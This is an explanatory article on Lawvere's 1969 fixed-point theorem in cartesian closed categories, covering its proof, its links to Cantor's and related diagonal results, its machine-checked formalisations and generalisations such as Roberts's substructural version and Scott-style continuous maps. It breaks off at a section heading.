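# Lawvere's 1969 Paper "Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories": The Theorem and Its Proof

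## What was Lawvere trying to explain, and what must a reader know first?

*Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* is a twelve-page paper in mathematical logic by the American mathematician F. William Lawvere (1937–2023). He presented it at the Battelle conference in Seattle in 1968 and published it in 1969. A 2006 reprint adds his retrospective commentary. In the paper, he proves one short theorem about fixed points, which are points that a map sends to themselves, and uses it to explain four famous results in set theory and logic.

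The four results concern quite different subjects. Georg Cantor showed in 1891 that no function defined on a set A has every subset of A among its values, so a set always has more subsets than elements. Bertrand Russell noticed in 1901 that no set can have as its members exactly the sets that do not belong to themselves. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. In the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, the theorem is that any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic and mechanically recognisable axioms has a sentence that it neither proves nor refutes. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. Such a theory has no formula that, for every sentence, is provably equivalent to that sentence when applied to its code number.

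But the arguments for them look alike. Each starts from a relation with two places, such as "x belongs to the set listed under y" or "the formula with number y holds of the number x". Each then puts the same thing into both places and reverses the answer. In a table with the same labels on its rows and columns, the entries whose two labels match lie on the diagonal, which is why these are called "diagonal arguments". Lawvere opened the paper by calling the similarity well known and taking it as a hint that the arguments "should all be special cases of a single theorem". Such a theorem needs a setting general enough to include both sets and formal theories. Lawvere chose cartesian closed categories, and a reader mainly needs to know what that term means before starting.

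### Objects, maps and points

Two functions between sets compose when the first ends where the second begins, and every set has an identity function that changes nothing. The definition of a category generalizes this structure. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2026) defines a category as having objects, morphisms (or maps) between them, an identity morphism for each object, and an associative composition, which means that brackets in a chain of morphisms make no difference. The composite v∘u means first u, then v; Lawvere wrote composites in the opposite order. Topological spaces with continuous functions form a category. So does any ordered collection, with a single morphism from x to y whenever x ≤ y, although these morphisms are not functions.

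The definition of a category does not refer to what is inside its objects, so "element" has to be redefined in terms of morphisms. Every set has exactly one function into a given one-element set, and each function from that one-element set to a set X picks out an element of X. In a general category, a terminal object, written 1, is an object with exactly one morphism to it from every object. A morphism from 1 to X is called a point of X, and points take the place of elements.

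The product of two sets A and B is the set of pairs (a, b), with two projections that return the first and second entry. In general, a product A×B is an object with projections to A and to B such that, for any two morphisms u: X → A and v: X → B, there is exactly one morphism ⟨u, v⟩: X → A×B whose composites with the projections are u and v. Pairing the identity of A with itself gives the diagonal δ: A → A×A, which formalizes putting the same thing into both places. In sets, it sends a to (a, a).

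### Maps as objects, and currying

The functions from a set A to a set Y form a set, written Y^A. The notation comes from the number of these functions, which is n^m when A has m elements and Y has n. Evaluation is the function that takes an element a of A and a function φ from A to Y and returns φ(a).

A function f of two arguments, from A×X to Y, can be turned into a function from X to Y^A. For each fixed x, f becomes a function of a alone, which is an element of Y^A, and the new function sends x to that element. The step is reversible. If A, X and Y have m, k and n elements, there are n^(mk) functions from A×X to Y and (n^m)^k functions from X to Y^A, and these numbers are equal. Logicians call the step currying, after Haskell Curry. Lawvere called its result the λ-transform.

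In a general category, an exponential is an object Y^A together with an evaluation morphism ev: A×Y^A → Y. For every f: A×X → Y, there must be exactly one h: X → Y^A with ev∘(id×h) = f. Here id×h leaves the entry from A alone and applies h to the entry from X. A category with a terminal object, all binary products and all exponentials is cartesian closed.

Higuchi illustrates currying with the exclusive-or of two bits, a⊕x, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. A function from {0,1} to {0,1} can be written as the pair of its values at 0 and 1, so there are four such functions: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). With x fixed at 0, a⊕x equals a, which is the function (0,1). With x fixed at 1, it is the opposite of a, which is (1,0). The curried form of exclusive-or therefore sends 0 to (0,1) and 1 to (1,0). Evaluating these functions recovers exclusive-or. For example, (1,0)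 has value 0 at 1, which equals 1⊕1.

The curried map never reaches the two constant functions, (0,0) and (1,1). Higuchi shows how the diagonal finds one of them. Putting the same bit in both places gives a⊕a, which is always 0, and reversing the answer gives the constant 1, or (1,1). So in a cartesian closed category, a function of two arguments can always be turned into a list of functions of one argument, but the list may be incomplete. Lawvere's theorem is about what follows when the list is complete.

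The paper repeatedly uses currying in the special case where X is the terminal object 1. Since A×1 is isomorphic to A, currying then turns each morphism f: A → Y into a point of Y^A, which Higuchi calls the name of f. Evaluating the name of f at a point a of A gives f∘a.

Lawvere remarked in a companion paper, *Adjointness in Foundations* (1969), that most categories are not cartesian closed. The category of finite sets is, and so is the category of partially ordered sets with order-preserving maps, where Y^A is the set of order-preserving maps from A to Y, ordered pointwise. The usual category of topological spaces is not. Lawvere told Clementino and Picado in *An Interview with F. William Lawvere* that a 1949 lecture by the topologist Witold Hurewicz was the first major effort to replace it with a cartesian closed category.

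### Why points can miss a difference

Two functions between sets are equal if they agree at every element. The definition of a category does not guarantee that two morphisms are equal if they agree at every point, and Lawvere says in the diagonal paper that he does not assume this.

Higuchi's counterexample uses sets with a symmetry. Each object is a set on which a two-element group acts, and the group's non-trivial element either fixes an element of the set or swaps it with another. The morphisms are the functions that respect the symmetry. Let A = {*, a, b}, where the symmetry fixes * and swaps a with b, and let B = {0, 1}, with both elements fixed. The map u sends everything to 0, while v sends * to 0 and both a and b to 1. Both maps respect the symmetry. The terminal object 1 has a single element, which is fixed, and a morphism from 1 must send it to a fixed element, so the only point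 of A is *. The maps u and v agree at *, but they differ at a and b, which no morphism from 1 can pick out.

Lawvere told Clementino and Picado that Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane, the founders of category theory, had already found in the 1940s that different morphisms can agree on every point. They met this in a category of spaces whose morphisms are continuous maps, with two maps counted as equal when one can be deformed into the other. In that category a circle has only one point, because any position on it can slide to any other, but wrapping the circle around itself once and wrapping it around twice are different morphisms. When points do distinguish the morphisms of a category, 1 is called a generator.

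### Adjunction, and the program behind the paper

Lawvere did not define cartesian closed categories in quite the way given above. He used adjunctions, and currying is a good place to see what those are. A functor carries the objects of one category to objects of another, and morphisms to morphisms, in such a way that identities and composites survive. For a fixed A, one functor sends X to A×X and another sends Y to Y^A. Currying matches the morphisms A×X → Y one-to-one with the morphisms X → Y^A:

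Hom(A×X, Y) ≅ Hom(X, Y^A),

where Hom(P, Q) stands for the set of morphisms from P to Q. The match is also natural, which means that it respects changes of X and Y. Swap 0 and 1 in the second slot of exclusive-or before currying, and the result sends 0 to (1,0) and 1 to (0,1); curry first and swap afterwards, and the result is the same. Whenever two functors F and U have such a natural match between morphisms F(X) → Y and morphisms X → U(Y), F is left adjoint to U and U is right adjoint to F.

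Daniel Kan introduced adjoint functors in 1958. They were useful to Lawvere because a functor has at most one right adjoint, up to isomorphism, so specifying the functor determines the construction. The product is also a right adjoint, since a pair of morphisms X → A and X → B corresponds to a single morphism X → A×B. The terminal object is one too, in a degenerate way. The diagonal paper therefore defines a cartesian closed category by requiring only three kinds of right adjoint: the terminal object, products and exponentials.

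By 1968 Lawvere had been looking for adjoints in logic for at least five years. His doctoral thesis, written under Eilenberg at Columbia University and defended in May 1963, gave a categorical account of algebraic theories such as the theory of groups. It also treated categories as objects and functors as morphisms, so that the exponential B^A is the category of all functors from A to B. Lawvere defined this exponential by the adjunction instead of constructing it first and proving the adjunction later, a step that the 2006 commentary on the diagonal paper singles out.

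The same year, at a meeting on model theory in Berkeley, he announced that quantifiers are adjoint to substitution, as he recalled in the second part of the interview, in the bulletin of the Portuguese mathematics centre CIM. Suppose f is a function from X to Y. Substitution turns a property ψ of elements of Y into a property of elements of X, namely ψ(f(x)). Going the other way, a property φ on X gives the property "some x with f(x) = y has φ" on Y. Call it ∃φ. Then

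∃φ entails ψ exactly when φ(x) entails ψ(f(x)),

which has the same shape as the currying bijection, with entailments in place of morphisms. "Some" is the left adjoint of substitution. "Every" is the right adjoint: ψ entails "every x with f(x) = y has φ" exactly when ψ(f(x)) entails φ(x). Marquis and Reyes, in *The History of Categorical Logic*, report that this observation convinced many mathematicians that Lawvere had the right analysis of quantifiers, which had until then been the obstacle to treating all of logic algebraically. They find the existential quantifier presented as an adjoint in print for the first time a few years later, in an abstract that Lawvere submitted in 1965.

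Lawvere's axioms for the category of sets followed in 1964. By his own account, they grew out of teaching at Reed College, where he had to base first-year calculus on foundations and found that standard Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory required too many layers of definition to get from its axioms to a derivative. His axioms are stated in terms of functions and composition. One axiom is that the category is cartesian closed, and another is that 1 is a generator. When Mac Lane first heard the idea, he told Lawvere that set theory could not do without elements. "Sets without elements" still became a slogan, and Mac Lane liked to repeat it. Lawvere told Clementino and Picado in 2007 that he had never proposed sets without elements and that the slogan had caused forty years of misunderstandings; he had only stopped treating membership as the basic notion, since an element is a special kind of map.

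Lawvere also needed cartesian closure for his work on physics. In lectures at Chicago in 1967, he proposed using categories for smooth geometry and dynamics, with function spaces as a central tool. The Seattle paper came a year later. Its two companions are *Adjointness in Foundations* and the 1970 paper "Equality in Hyperdoctrines and Comprehension Schema as an Adjoint Functor". The Lawvere Archives' *The Work of F. William Lawvere* lists the three as numbers eight to ten of his publications. Marquis and Reyes read them as parts of one foundational program, at that stage more announced than carried out.

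In 1969–70, at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Lawvere and Myles Tierney developed the concept of an elementary topos. This is a cartesian closed category that also has pullbacks, which generalise the inverse image of a subset, and an object of truth values Ω such that the subobjects of any X correspond to the morphisms X → Ω. In the category of sets, Ω is {0,1}. The diagonal paper does not go quite this far. It has an object of truth values, written 2, but assumes very little about it and relies mostly on cartesian closure.

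### Type theory and propositional logic

In the introduction to the diagonal paper, Lawvere describes cartesian closed categories as a "common abstraction of type theory and propositional logic" and leaves the explanation to the companion papers. He dated the observation to 1963.

Type theory sorts mathematical expressions into types and allows a function to act only on arguments of the right type. The objects of a cartesian closed category can be read as types and the morphisms as terms. A×B is then the type of pairs, Y^A the type of functions, and evaluation the act of applying a function to an argument. The diagonal paper illustrates this with truth values. If the category has an object 2 that consists of two copies of 1 side by side, one for true and one for false, then an attribute of X is a morphism φ: X → 2. Its name is a point of 2^X, which one can think of as the subset of things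 with that attribute. Evaluating the name at a point x gives the truth value φ(x), so evaluation plays the part of membership. Set theorists take it as an axiom of comprehension that x belongs to the subset named by φ exactly when φ holds of x. Here that statement is an instance of the equation for evaluation.

For propositional logic, let the objects be propositions, with a morphism from α to β when α entails β. Every proposition entails "true", so "true" is the terminal object. The product of α and β is "α and β". The exponential is the implication α ⇒ ψ, and currying becomes a familiar rule:

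"α and ξ" entails ψ exactly when ξ entails α ⇒ ψ.

The evaluation morphism goes from "α and (α ⇒ ψ)" to ψ, which is modus ponens, as Lawvere notes in *Adjointness in Foundations*. So applying a function to an argument and drawing a conclusion from an implication are the same operation in two different categories.

The analogy between types and propositions has a limit. In the category of propositions there is at most one morphism from α to β, which records that a proof exists but not which proof it is. A category of types may have many morphisms between the same two objects. In 2006 Lawvere sharply objected to the fashion of calling the relationship an isomorphism, because passing from types to propositions loses that information. The logic is also weaker than classical logic, because cartesian closure does not guarantee that a proposition follows from its double negation.

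Quantifiers need more structure, which Lawvere called a hyperdoctrine. A hyperdoctrine has a cartesian closed category of types and, for each type X, a cartesian closed category of attributes of X. Substitution connects the categories of attributes, and the existential and universal quantifiers are its left and right adjoints. Seely (1983), in *Hyperdoctrines, Natural Deduction and the Beck Condition*, later showed that hyperdoctrines are equivalent to first-order intuitionistic theories with equality.

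### Operators on functions

A good part of the diagonal paper is unrelated to diagonals and concerns categories that have products but lack some exponentials, such as the category of finite-dimensional smooth manifolds. Lawvere asks what a map between function spaces should be when those spaces are missing. Maps into a missing Y^A can be uncurried and treated as maps out of a product. Maps out of Y^A, such as integration, which takes a whole function as its input, are harder to handle. Lawvere defined a natural operator from B^A to D^C as a rule that, for every object X, turns each morphism A×X → B into a morphism C×X → D, compatibly with changes of X. Here X can be thought of as a set of parameters, and a morphism A×X → B as a family of maps from A to B. His Proposition 2.3 says that if 1 is a generator, the operator is determined by its effect on single maps A → B, and that a function from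 maps A → B to maps C → D comes from a natural operator exactly when it carries each such family to a family that is again a morphism of the category. For smooth functions, this means that smoothly varying inputs must give smoothly varying outputs. He left it to specialists to compare the definition with practice, and the 2006 commentary reports that it agreed well. Lawvere, Stephen Schanuel and William Zame showed that the natural functionals on smooth functions, or at least the linear ones, are the distributions of compact support, the generalised functions that analysts already used for the purpose. Alfred Frölicher, Andreas Kriegl and Peter Michor built a large theory of smooth analysis in two books, published in 1988 and 1997, relying in part on Jan Boman's 1967 result that a function is smooth if it is smooth along every smooth curve. For computable functions, Philip Mulry constructed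 a topos in 1982 that contains two rival notions of higher-order recursive functional, the Banach–Mazur and the Ershov versions. In 2006 Lawvere was still puzzled about why one-dimensional probes such as curves should settle questions about infinite-dimensional function spaces in so many unrelated subjects, and he hoped that somebody would find a common reason.

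## What does the theorem say, and how is it proved?

For sets, the argument behind the theorem fits in a small table. Take a set A with three elements, 1, 2 and 3, and a function g that assigns to each element of A a function from A to {0,1}. Row x lists the values of the function g(x):

| | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g(2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| g(3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal, read from the top left, is (0,1,1). Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1,0,0), and this function is not in the table, because it differs from g(1) at 1, from g(2) at 2 and from g(3) at 3. Counting also shows that the table is incomplete, since it has three rows and there are eight functions from A to {0,1}. But the diagonal argument doesn't use counting, so it works just as well for a table with infinitely many rows and columns, and it produces a particular function that the table misses.

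Now let Y be any set of values, and suppose that every function from A to Y appears as a row of the table. Let t be any function from Y to itself, and apply t to every entry on the diagonal. The result is a function from A to Y, so it appears as some row x. The entry in row x and column x is the diagonal entry for x, but it is also t of that diagonal entry, because row x was made by applying t to the diagonal. So t leaves this entry unchanged. Swapping 0 and 1 changes both values, which is why the swapped diagonal could not have a row.

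### Two kinds of surjectivity

To carry this over to other categories, Lawvere had to define a complete list in terms of points. He calls a morphism g: X → Z point-surjective if for every point z of Z there is a point x of X with g∘x = z. In sets, this is ordinary surjectivity. In other categories, point-surjectivity can be much weaker, because Z may have few points. In the category of sets with a symmetry, for example, the object A = {\*, a, b} has only the point \*. The morphism from 1 to A that picks out \* is therefore point-surjective, although it misses a and b.

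For morphisms into an exponential, Lawvere gives a weaker condition still. He calls g: X → Y^A weakly point-surjective if for every f: A → Y there is a point x of X such that, for every point a of A,

ev∘⟨a, g∘x⟩ = f∘a.

In the table, row x has the same values as f at every point. Every point-surjective g meets this condition because the name of f is a point of Y^A. Some x therefore has g∘x equal to that name, and evaluating the name at a gives f∘a.

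The converse fails, because two morphisms can agree at every point and still differ, as nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* points out. Sets with a symmetry again give an example. Let B = {0,1}, with both elements fixed. There are four morphisms from A to B, since a morphism can send \* to either value and must send a and b to the same value. Take a list of only the two constant morphisms. Every morphism from A to B agrees with one of them at \*, the only point, so the list is weakly point-surjective. It is not point-surjective, because it leaves out the other two morphisms. If 1 is a generator, the two conditions on g coincide.

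### The theorem and its proof

An endomorphism of Y is a morphism from Y to itself. Y has the fixed point property if every endomorphism t of Y has a point y with t∘y = y. Lawvere's theorem, which has the number 1.1 in the 2006 reprint and no number in the 1969 printing, is this:

**Theorem 1.1.** In any cartesian closed category, if there is an object A with a weakly point-surjective morphism g: A → Y^A, then Y has the fixed point property.

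Later authors often assume that g is point-surjective. Their version follows from Lawvere's because every point-surjective g is also weakly point-surjective. In both versions, the points of A label the rows and the columns.

For the proof, let t be any endomorphism of Y.

1. Uncurry g to get ḡ: A×A → Y. Its value ḡ∘⟨a, x⟩ = ev∘⟨a, g∘x⟩ is the entry in row x and column a.
2. Let f = t∘ḡ∘δ, which is the diagonal with t applied to it. Since δ∘a = ⟨a, a⟩, we have f∘a = t∘ḡ∘⟨a, a⟩ for every point a of A.
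3. Since g is weakly point-surjective, there is a point x of A that represents f. This means that ḡ∘⟨a, x⟩ = f∘a for every point a of A.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give ḡ∘⟨a, x⟩ = t∘ḡ∘⟨a, a⟩ for every point a of A.
5. But x is itself a point of A, so we can take a = x. Then ḡ∘⟨x, x⟩ = t∘ḡ∘⟨x, x⟩.

So y = ḡ∘⟨x, x⟩ is a point of Y with t∘y = y, which completes the proof. Bauer (2019), in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*, gives a two-line version of the argument for sets. In the notation used here, we choose x so that g(x) is the function a ↦ t(g(a)(a)), and then g(x)(x) = t(g(x)(x)).

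The exponential appears only in step 1, where it lets us treat g as a table. The product supplies the pairs and the diagonal. We use surjectivity only in step 3, and only for the morphism f. Step 5 requires the rows and columns to have the same labels, since ⟨x, x⟩ would otherwise make no sense. Although x represents f at every point of A, we use this only at the point x.

The point x depends on t, because f does. For a given t, the table needs to contain only the row for f. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, and the rows are (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (1,0,2). The diagonal is (0,1,2). If t swaps 0 and 1 and fixes 2, it turns the diagonal into (1,0,2), which is the third row. The third entry of that row is 2, which is a fixed point of t. So the argument works for this t, even though the table has only three of the 27 possible functions. If t instead sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, the diagonal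 becomes (1,2,0), which cannot be in the table because this t has no fixed point. But t can have a fixed point even when the row is missing. The function that sends everything to 2 has 2 as a fixed point, but (2,2,2) is not a row.

In the paper, Lawvere writes the proof in a different notation. He composes from left to right, so he writes a.f for f∘a and y.t = y for a fixed point. Step 4 becomes ⟨a, x⟩ḡ = ⟨a, a⟩ḡt. He also puts the argument before the index, so in ⟨a, x⟩ the column comes first and the row second. nLab puts the index first and writes the function before its argument, as in g(x)(a). The order makes no difference at the fixed point, where both entries are x, but a reader who mixes the two conventions in the earlier steps will confuse rows with columns.

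### The diagonal argument as the contrapositive

The diagonal argument, Lawvere remarks, is "just the contrapositive of our theorem". He states it as a corollary:

**Corollary 1.2.** If some t: Y → Y has t∘y ≠ y for every point y of Y, then no object A has a point-surjective, or even weakly point-surjective, morphism A → Y^A.

Cantor's theorem is the case in which Y is 2, the object of truth values, and t is negation. Since functions from A to 2 correspond to subsets of A, a list of subsets labelled by the elements of A is a function g: A → 2^A. The function f of the proof is true at exactly those a that do not belong to g(a), and these a form the set that textbooks use to prove Cantor's theorem.

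The last step is to show that negation has no fixed point. Suppose a truth value p were equal to its own negation. Then "p and not p", which is always false, would be the same as "p and p", which is p. So p would be false and its negation true, which would make true and false equal. nLab gives this calculation for the truth values of any topos, which may include values other than true and false.

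*On a proof of Cantor's theorem* (2007), a post on Bauer's blog Mathematics and Computation, gives two results that follow from other choices of Y. If Y is the set of natural numbers, adding 1 has no fixed point, so no list labelled by the natural numbers contains every infinite sequence of natural numbers. If Y is the real line, adding 1 is continuous and again has no fixed point, so no continuous function maps the real line onto the space of all continuous functions from the real line to itself.

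The same post discusses a question Paul Stadtmann had asked on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, whether Cantor's theorem needs the axiom of separation. This axiom says that the members of a given set that have a given property form a set. The textbook proof seems to need it, because the proof forms the set of all a that do not belong to g(a). Bauer answers that separation is not essential. In ordinary set theory, a weak form of it helps to show that sets form a cartesian closed category, and Cantor's theorem then follows from Lawvere's. Topos theory has exponentials among its axioms, so it does not need separation for this. One still has to assume that function spaces exist.

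### What the proof constructs

The proof of Theorem 1.1 is direct, whereas the usual proof of Cantor's theorem, a negative statement, derives a contradiction. Once we have x, the fixed point is ḡ∘⟨x, x⟩, and a short chain of equations shows that t fixes it. No step uses the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false, so the proof is valid in intuitionistic logic, which lacks that law.

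This matters more for the theorem than for its corollary. Bauer (2026) points out in *Classically laughable theorems* that, with excluded middle, the theorem applies to a set Y only if Y has exactly one element, in which case the fixed point is trivial. The contrapositive, which gives Cantor's theorem, is informative with or without excluded middle.

The proof of Cantor's theorem does not need excluded middle either. An intuitionistic proof that no complete list exists assumes that one does and derives a contradiction, as the diagonal argument does. The argument also shows something stronger than nonexistence, because for any list g it constructs a specific function that is not on it.

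If we read "there is a point x" in the hypothesis as giving a rule that picks a row for each f, the direct proof turns it into a rule that picks a fixed point for each t. If we read it as meaning only that some row exists, the proof shows only that some fixed point exists. Mathematicians often ignore the difference, but it affects how one states the theorem in some proof assistants.

### Machine-checked versions

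In *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, Bakke, Rijke and colleagues (2022) prove the version for functions between types in a few lines of Agda. Agda is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. They assume that a row exists for each function, without a rule for picking one, so they conclude only that a fixed point exists.

*Theory Fixed_Points*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, gives a longer version of the proof for the proof assistant Isabelle, then derives Cantor's theorem from the fact that negation has no fixed point. It works in an axiomatic category of sets in which 1 is a generator. The Isabelle proof uses that axiom to show that row x and f are equal as morphisms, then evaluates both at x. Lawvere's proof skips this step because it compares only values at points.

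A proof in the proof assistant Lean stays closer to Lawvere's paper. Leach-Krouse (2024), in *Lawvere fixed point theorem*, asked on the Lean community's forum in May 2024 whether Lean's mathematical library already had the theorem. That August, another user, mdnestor, posted a proof for all cartesian closed categories that starts from Lawvere's hypothesis of weak point-surjectivity. The main idea takes two lines, one to form f and one to name the fixed point. Much of the rest spells out routine steps that people omit on paper, such as passing between A and A×1.

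*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) proves Cantor's theorem in Lean using the lemma that no proposition equals its own negation. Lean's automated prover, grind, fails to find the proof by itself, so the human-written version supplies the diagonal function explicitly. This fits the proof of Theorem 1.1, where choosing f is the only inventive step.

Other formal proofs use the theorem to prove other results. One is in coq-paradoxes, a library for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) whose version 8.10.0 dates from 2019. *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* (Alonso, 2026) explains it in detail. One file concerns John Reynolds's 1984 result that System F, a formal language in which types can quantify over all types, has no model in which its types are ordinary sets. Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner recast this as a result about propositions in Rocq,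 where a proposition is a type and its proofs are the elements of that type. They show that no proposition H has enough distinct proofs to encode all propositions. An encoding is a function I that assigns each proposition a proof of H, and assigns two propositions the same proof only if they are logically equivalent.

Suppose there were such an encoding. Barras and Werner use it to construct a type A₀ and a function g from A₀ to the functions from A₀ to H. This g reaches every function that respects a certain equivalence relation on A₀, so A₀ and H can take the places of A and Y in Lawvere's theorem. In their lemma, `Lawvere_fixpoint`, t is any function from H to H, and q(a) = t(g(a)(a)). If q respects the relation, then some element p represents q, and t fixes g(p)(p) up to an equivalence on H. Only q has to respect the relation, because it is the only function that the proof needs to represent.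 Barras and Werner then take t to be negation, carried over to H using I. Negation would have a fixed point, which is impossible, so there is no such encoding. The file runs to nearly six hundred lines, and almost all the work is in constructing g. The final contradiction takes fewer than ten lines.

The file ends with a proof that, in Rocq, excluded middle implies that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Suppose some proposition had two different proofs, a and b. With excluded middle, we could assign a to every true proposition and b to every false one. Two propositions assigned the same proof would then be both true or both false, and so logically equivalent. But Barras and Werner have just ruled out this kind of encoding, so a and b must be equal.

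## Which assumptions does the theorem need, and when do they hold?

The proof of Theorem 1.1 uses the exponential Y^A only to turn g into the table ḡ: A×A → Y. If we start with the table, the proof needs only finite products, meaning a terminal object and all binary products. Lawvere states this version for any category that has them.

**Theorem 2.2.** For objects A and Y of such a category, the following statements cannot both be true:

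- (a) There is a morphism ḡ: A×A → Y such that every f: A → Y has a point x of A with ḡ∘⟨a, x⟩ = f∘a for every point a of A.
- (b) There is a morphism t: Y → Y with t∘y ≠ y for every point y of Y.

Lawvere left it to specialists to say whether the fixed-point theorem had any use for smooth maps between manifolds. It has at least one simple use. Adding 1 to a real number is a smooth map with no fixed point, so for any manifold A and any smooth function g: A×A → ℝ, there is a smooth function from A to ℝ that does not equal g(a, −) for any a in A.

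Lawvere proves Theorem 2.2 indirectly, by passing to a larger category. His Remark 2.1 says that any small category, one whose morphisms form a set, can be embedded in a cartesian closed category. The embedding sends each object Y to the functor that takes every object X to the set Hom(X, Y). This functor reverses the direction of morphisms, and the set-valued functors that do so form a cartesian closed category. By the Yoneda lemma, the original objects have exactly the same morphisms between them in the larger category, and the embedding preserves any products and exponentials. A table that satisfies (a) therefore still satisfies it in the larger category, where we can curry it and apply Theorem 1.1. If the original category is not small, we can keep just A, Y and their finite products.

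Lawvere calls this proof "somewhat ridiculous", since the direct proof works just as well when we start from ḡ. He wanted the embedding for his work on operators between function spaces. He started with exponentials because coming up with condition (a), or at least calling it surjectivity, seems to require thinking of ḡ as a family of morphisms from A to Y.

### Duplicating without discarding

Products are still more than the proof needs. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, found that it never uses the projections, the associativity of products, or the fact that 1 is terminal. Roberts keeps an operation # that combines two objects into one and two morphisms into one, and a chosen object P, whose morphisms into A play the part of points. Each object also needs a duplication morphism δ: A → A#A, and duplication has to be compatible with morphisms:

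(u#u)∘δ = δ∘u.

Duplicating and then applying u to both copies is the same as applying u and then duplicating. The proof needs this only for the point x that represents f. The resulting fixed point is a morphism from P to Y.

Roberts gives an example that Theorem 2.2 does not cover, using countably infinite sets and only finite-to-one functions, which send at most finitely many elements to any one value. The projection from ℕ×ℕ to ℕ is not finite-to-one, because infinitely many pairs share a first entry. But the diagonal map n ↦ (n, n) and the function n ↦ n + 1 are both finite-to-one, so if F: ℕ×ℕ → ℕ is finite-to-one, then n ↦ F(n, n) + 1 is too. This function differs from each row n ↦ F(m, n) at n = m, so it is not a row of F. For example, if F(m, n) = m + n, the missing function is n ↦ 2n + 1, which equals 2m + 1 at n = m, where row m equals 2m.

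Roberts connects this with substructural logics, which drop some of the usual rules for handling premises. A projection corresponds to weakening, the rule that lets us ignore a premise, and a diagonal corresponds to contraction, the rule that lets us use a premise twice. The diagonal argument needs contraction, but it does not need weakening or exchange (the rule that lets us reorder premises). Linear logic has a way of combining two propositions, but it restricts contraction, so the proof does not automatically carry over to it.

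Roberts also shows that Theorem 2.2 is less general than it looks. Its hypothesis and conclusion depend only on what morphisms do to points, so we can identify morphisms that agree at every point without affecting either. We can then treat the objects as sets with some structure and the morphisms as functions that preserve it.

### Why an epimorphism is not enough

The theorem needs the morphism g from A to Y^A to be weakly point-surjective. An arbitrary morphism is not enough, because every set A has a function to {0,1}^A, such as a constant one, yet negation on {0,1} has no fixed point.

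The theorem can fail if we assume only an epimorphism, a morphism e: X → Z such that different morphisms out of Z remain different after composition with e. This is a more natural substitute because the epimorphisms in sets are exactly the surjections, but nLab gives a counterexample in the compactly generated Hausdorff spaces, a cartesian closed category that topologists often use in place of all topological spaces. Let S be the circle and give ℕ the discrete topology, so that S^ℕ is the space of infinite sequences of points on the circle. Two sequences are close if their first k entries are close, for some large k.

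There are countably many sequences in S^ℕ whose entries all lie at rational angles, with all but finitely many at angle 0, so we can list them with a map e: ℕ → S^ℕ. These sequences are dense in S^ℕ, and two continuous maps into a Hausdorff space are equal if they agree on a dense set, so e is an epimorphism. But a quarter turn of the circle fixes no point, and the diagonal argument gives a sequence that e misses, whose nth entry is the nth entry of e(n) moved by a quarter turn.

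In a topos, an epimorphism is enough to get the contradiction in Cantor's theorem, as nLab also shows. Suppose there were an epimorphism from X to Z = Ω^X, where Ω is the object of truth values. Sending each subobject of X to its image in Z gives a morphism from Ω^X to Ω^Z, that is, from Z to Ω^Z. Every subobject of Z is the image of its inverse image, so this morphism has a right inverse, and a morphism with a right inverse is point-surjective. By Lawvere's theorem, negation would then have a fixed point, which would make true equal to false.

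### Complete lists of continuous maps

Bauer noted that, for ordinary sets, a set A can list all the functions from A to Y only if Y has exactly one element. If Y has two different elements b and c, the function that sends b to c and everything else to b has no fixed point, so no such list exists. Y also cannot be empty, because the table of function values needs entries from Y. If Y has one element, any non-empty A works, because there is only one function to list.

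A category with fewer morphisms can avoid this problem, because it may not include the function that swaps b and c. Higuchi gives an example where Y is the collection D of all sets of natural numbers and the morphisms from D to D are the continuous maps. A map f is continuous if n belongs to f(b) exactly when n belongs to f(u) for some finite subset u of b. Taking the complement of a set is not continuous, because adding a number to the input removes it from the output.

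In this category, A can also be D, because a set of numbers can describe a continuous map. We read each number in the set as an instruction of the form "once the input contains u, output n", where u is a finite set. We code the instruction using p, the sum of 2^i for all i in u. The code is (p+n)(p+n+1)/2 + n, and every natural number is the code of exactly one instruction.

Take the set {14, 98}. The number 14 codes "always output 4", since u is empty, p = 0 and 4·5/2 + 4 = 14. The number 98 codes "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2", since p = 2 + 4 = 6 and 13·14/2 + 7 = 98. The set therefore describes this map:

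| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| empty set | {4} |
| {1} | {4} |
| {1, 2} | {4, 7} |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | {4, 7} |

The notation a·b means the output of applying the instructions in a to the input b. Every continuous map f from D to D is described by the set of all instructions "once the input contains u, output n" with n in f(u). So every such map sends b to a·b for some a in D, and by Lawvere's theorem it has a fixed point. This does not contradict Cantor's theorem, because most functions from D to D are not continuous.

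The fixed point comes from applying a set of instructions to itself. Given f, let x be a set of instructions for the continuous map a ↦ f(a·a). Then x·x = f(x·x). If f adds 1 to every number in its input and then inserts 0, the only fixed point is the set of all natural numbers, so x·x is that set. If f only inserts 0, every set that contains 0 is a fixed point, and the theorem does not determine which of them x·x is.

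The same construction gives a well-known expression in the untyped lambda calculus, a formal language in which any expression can act as a function on any other, including itself. There λa.M stands for the function that takes a to M, and

λf.(λa.f(a a))(λa.f(a a))

is a fixed-point combinator: applied to any f, it returns a fixed point of f. This is more than Theorem 1.1 promises, since one expression handles every f. Higuchi derives a corresponding continuous operator on D from an extra fact, that the description of a continuous map can itself be chosen continuously. Raymond Smullyan asked whether composition and duplication alone could produce such a combinator. Richard Statman found one, which Roberts quotes: B(WW)(BW(BBB)), where Bxyz = x(yz) and Wxy = xyy.

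### A topos where the natural numbers list the reals

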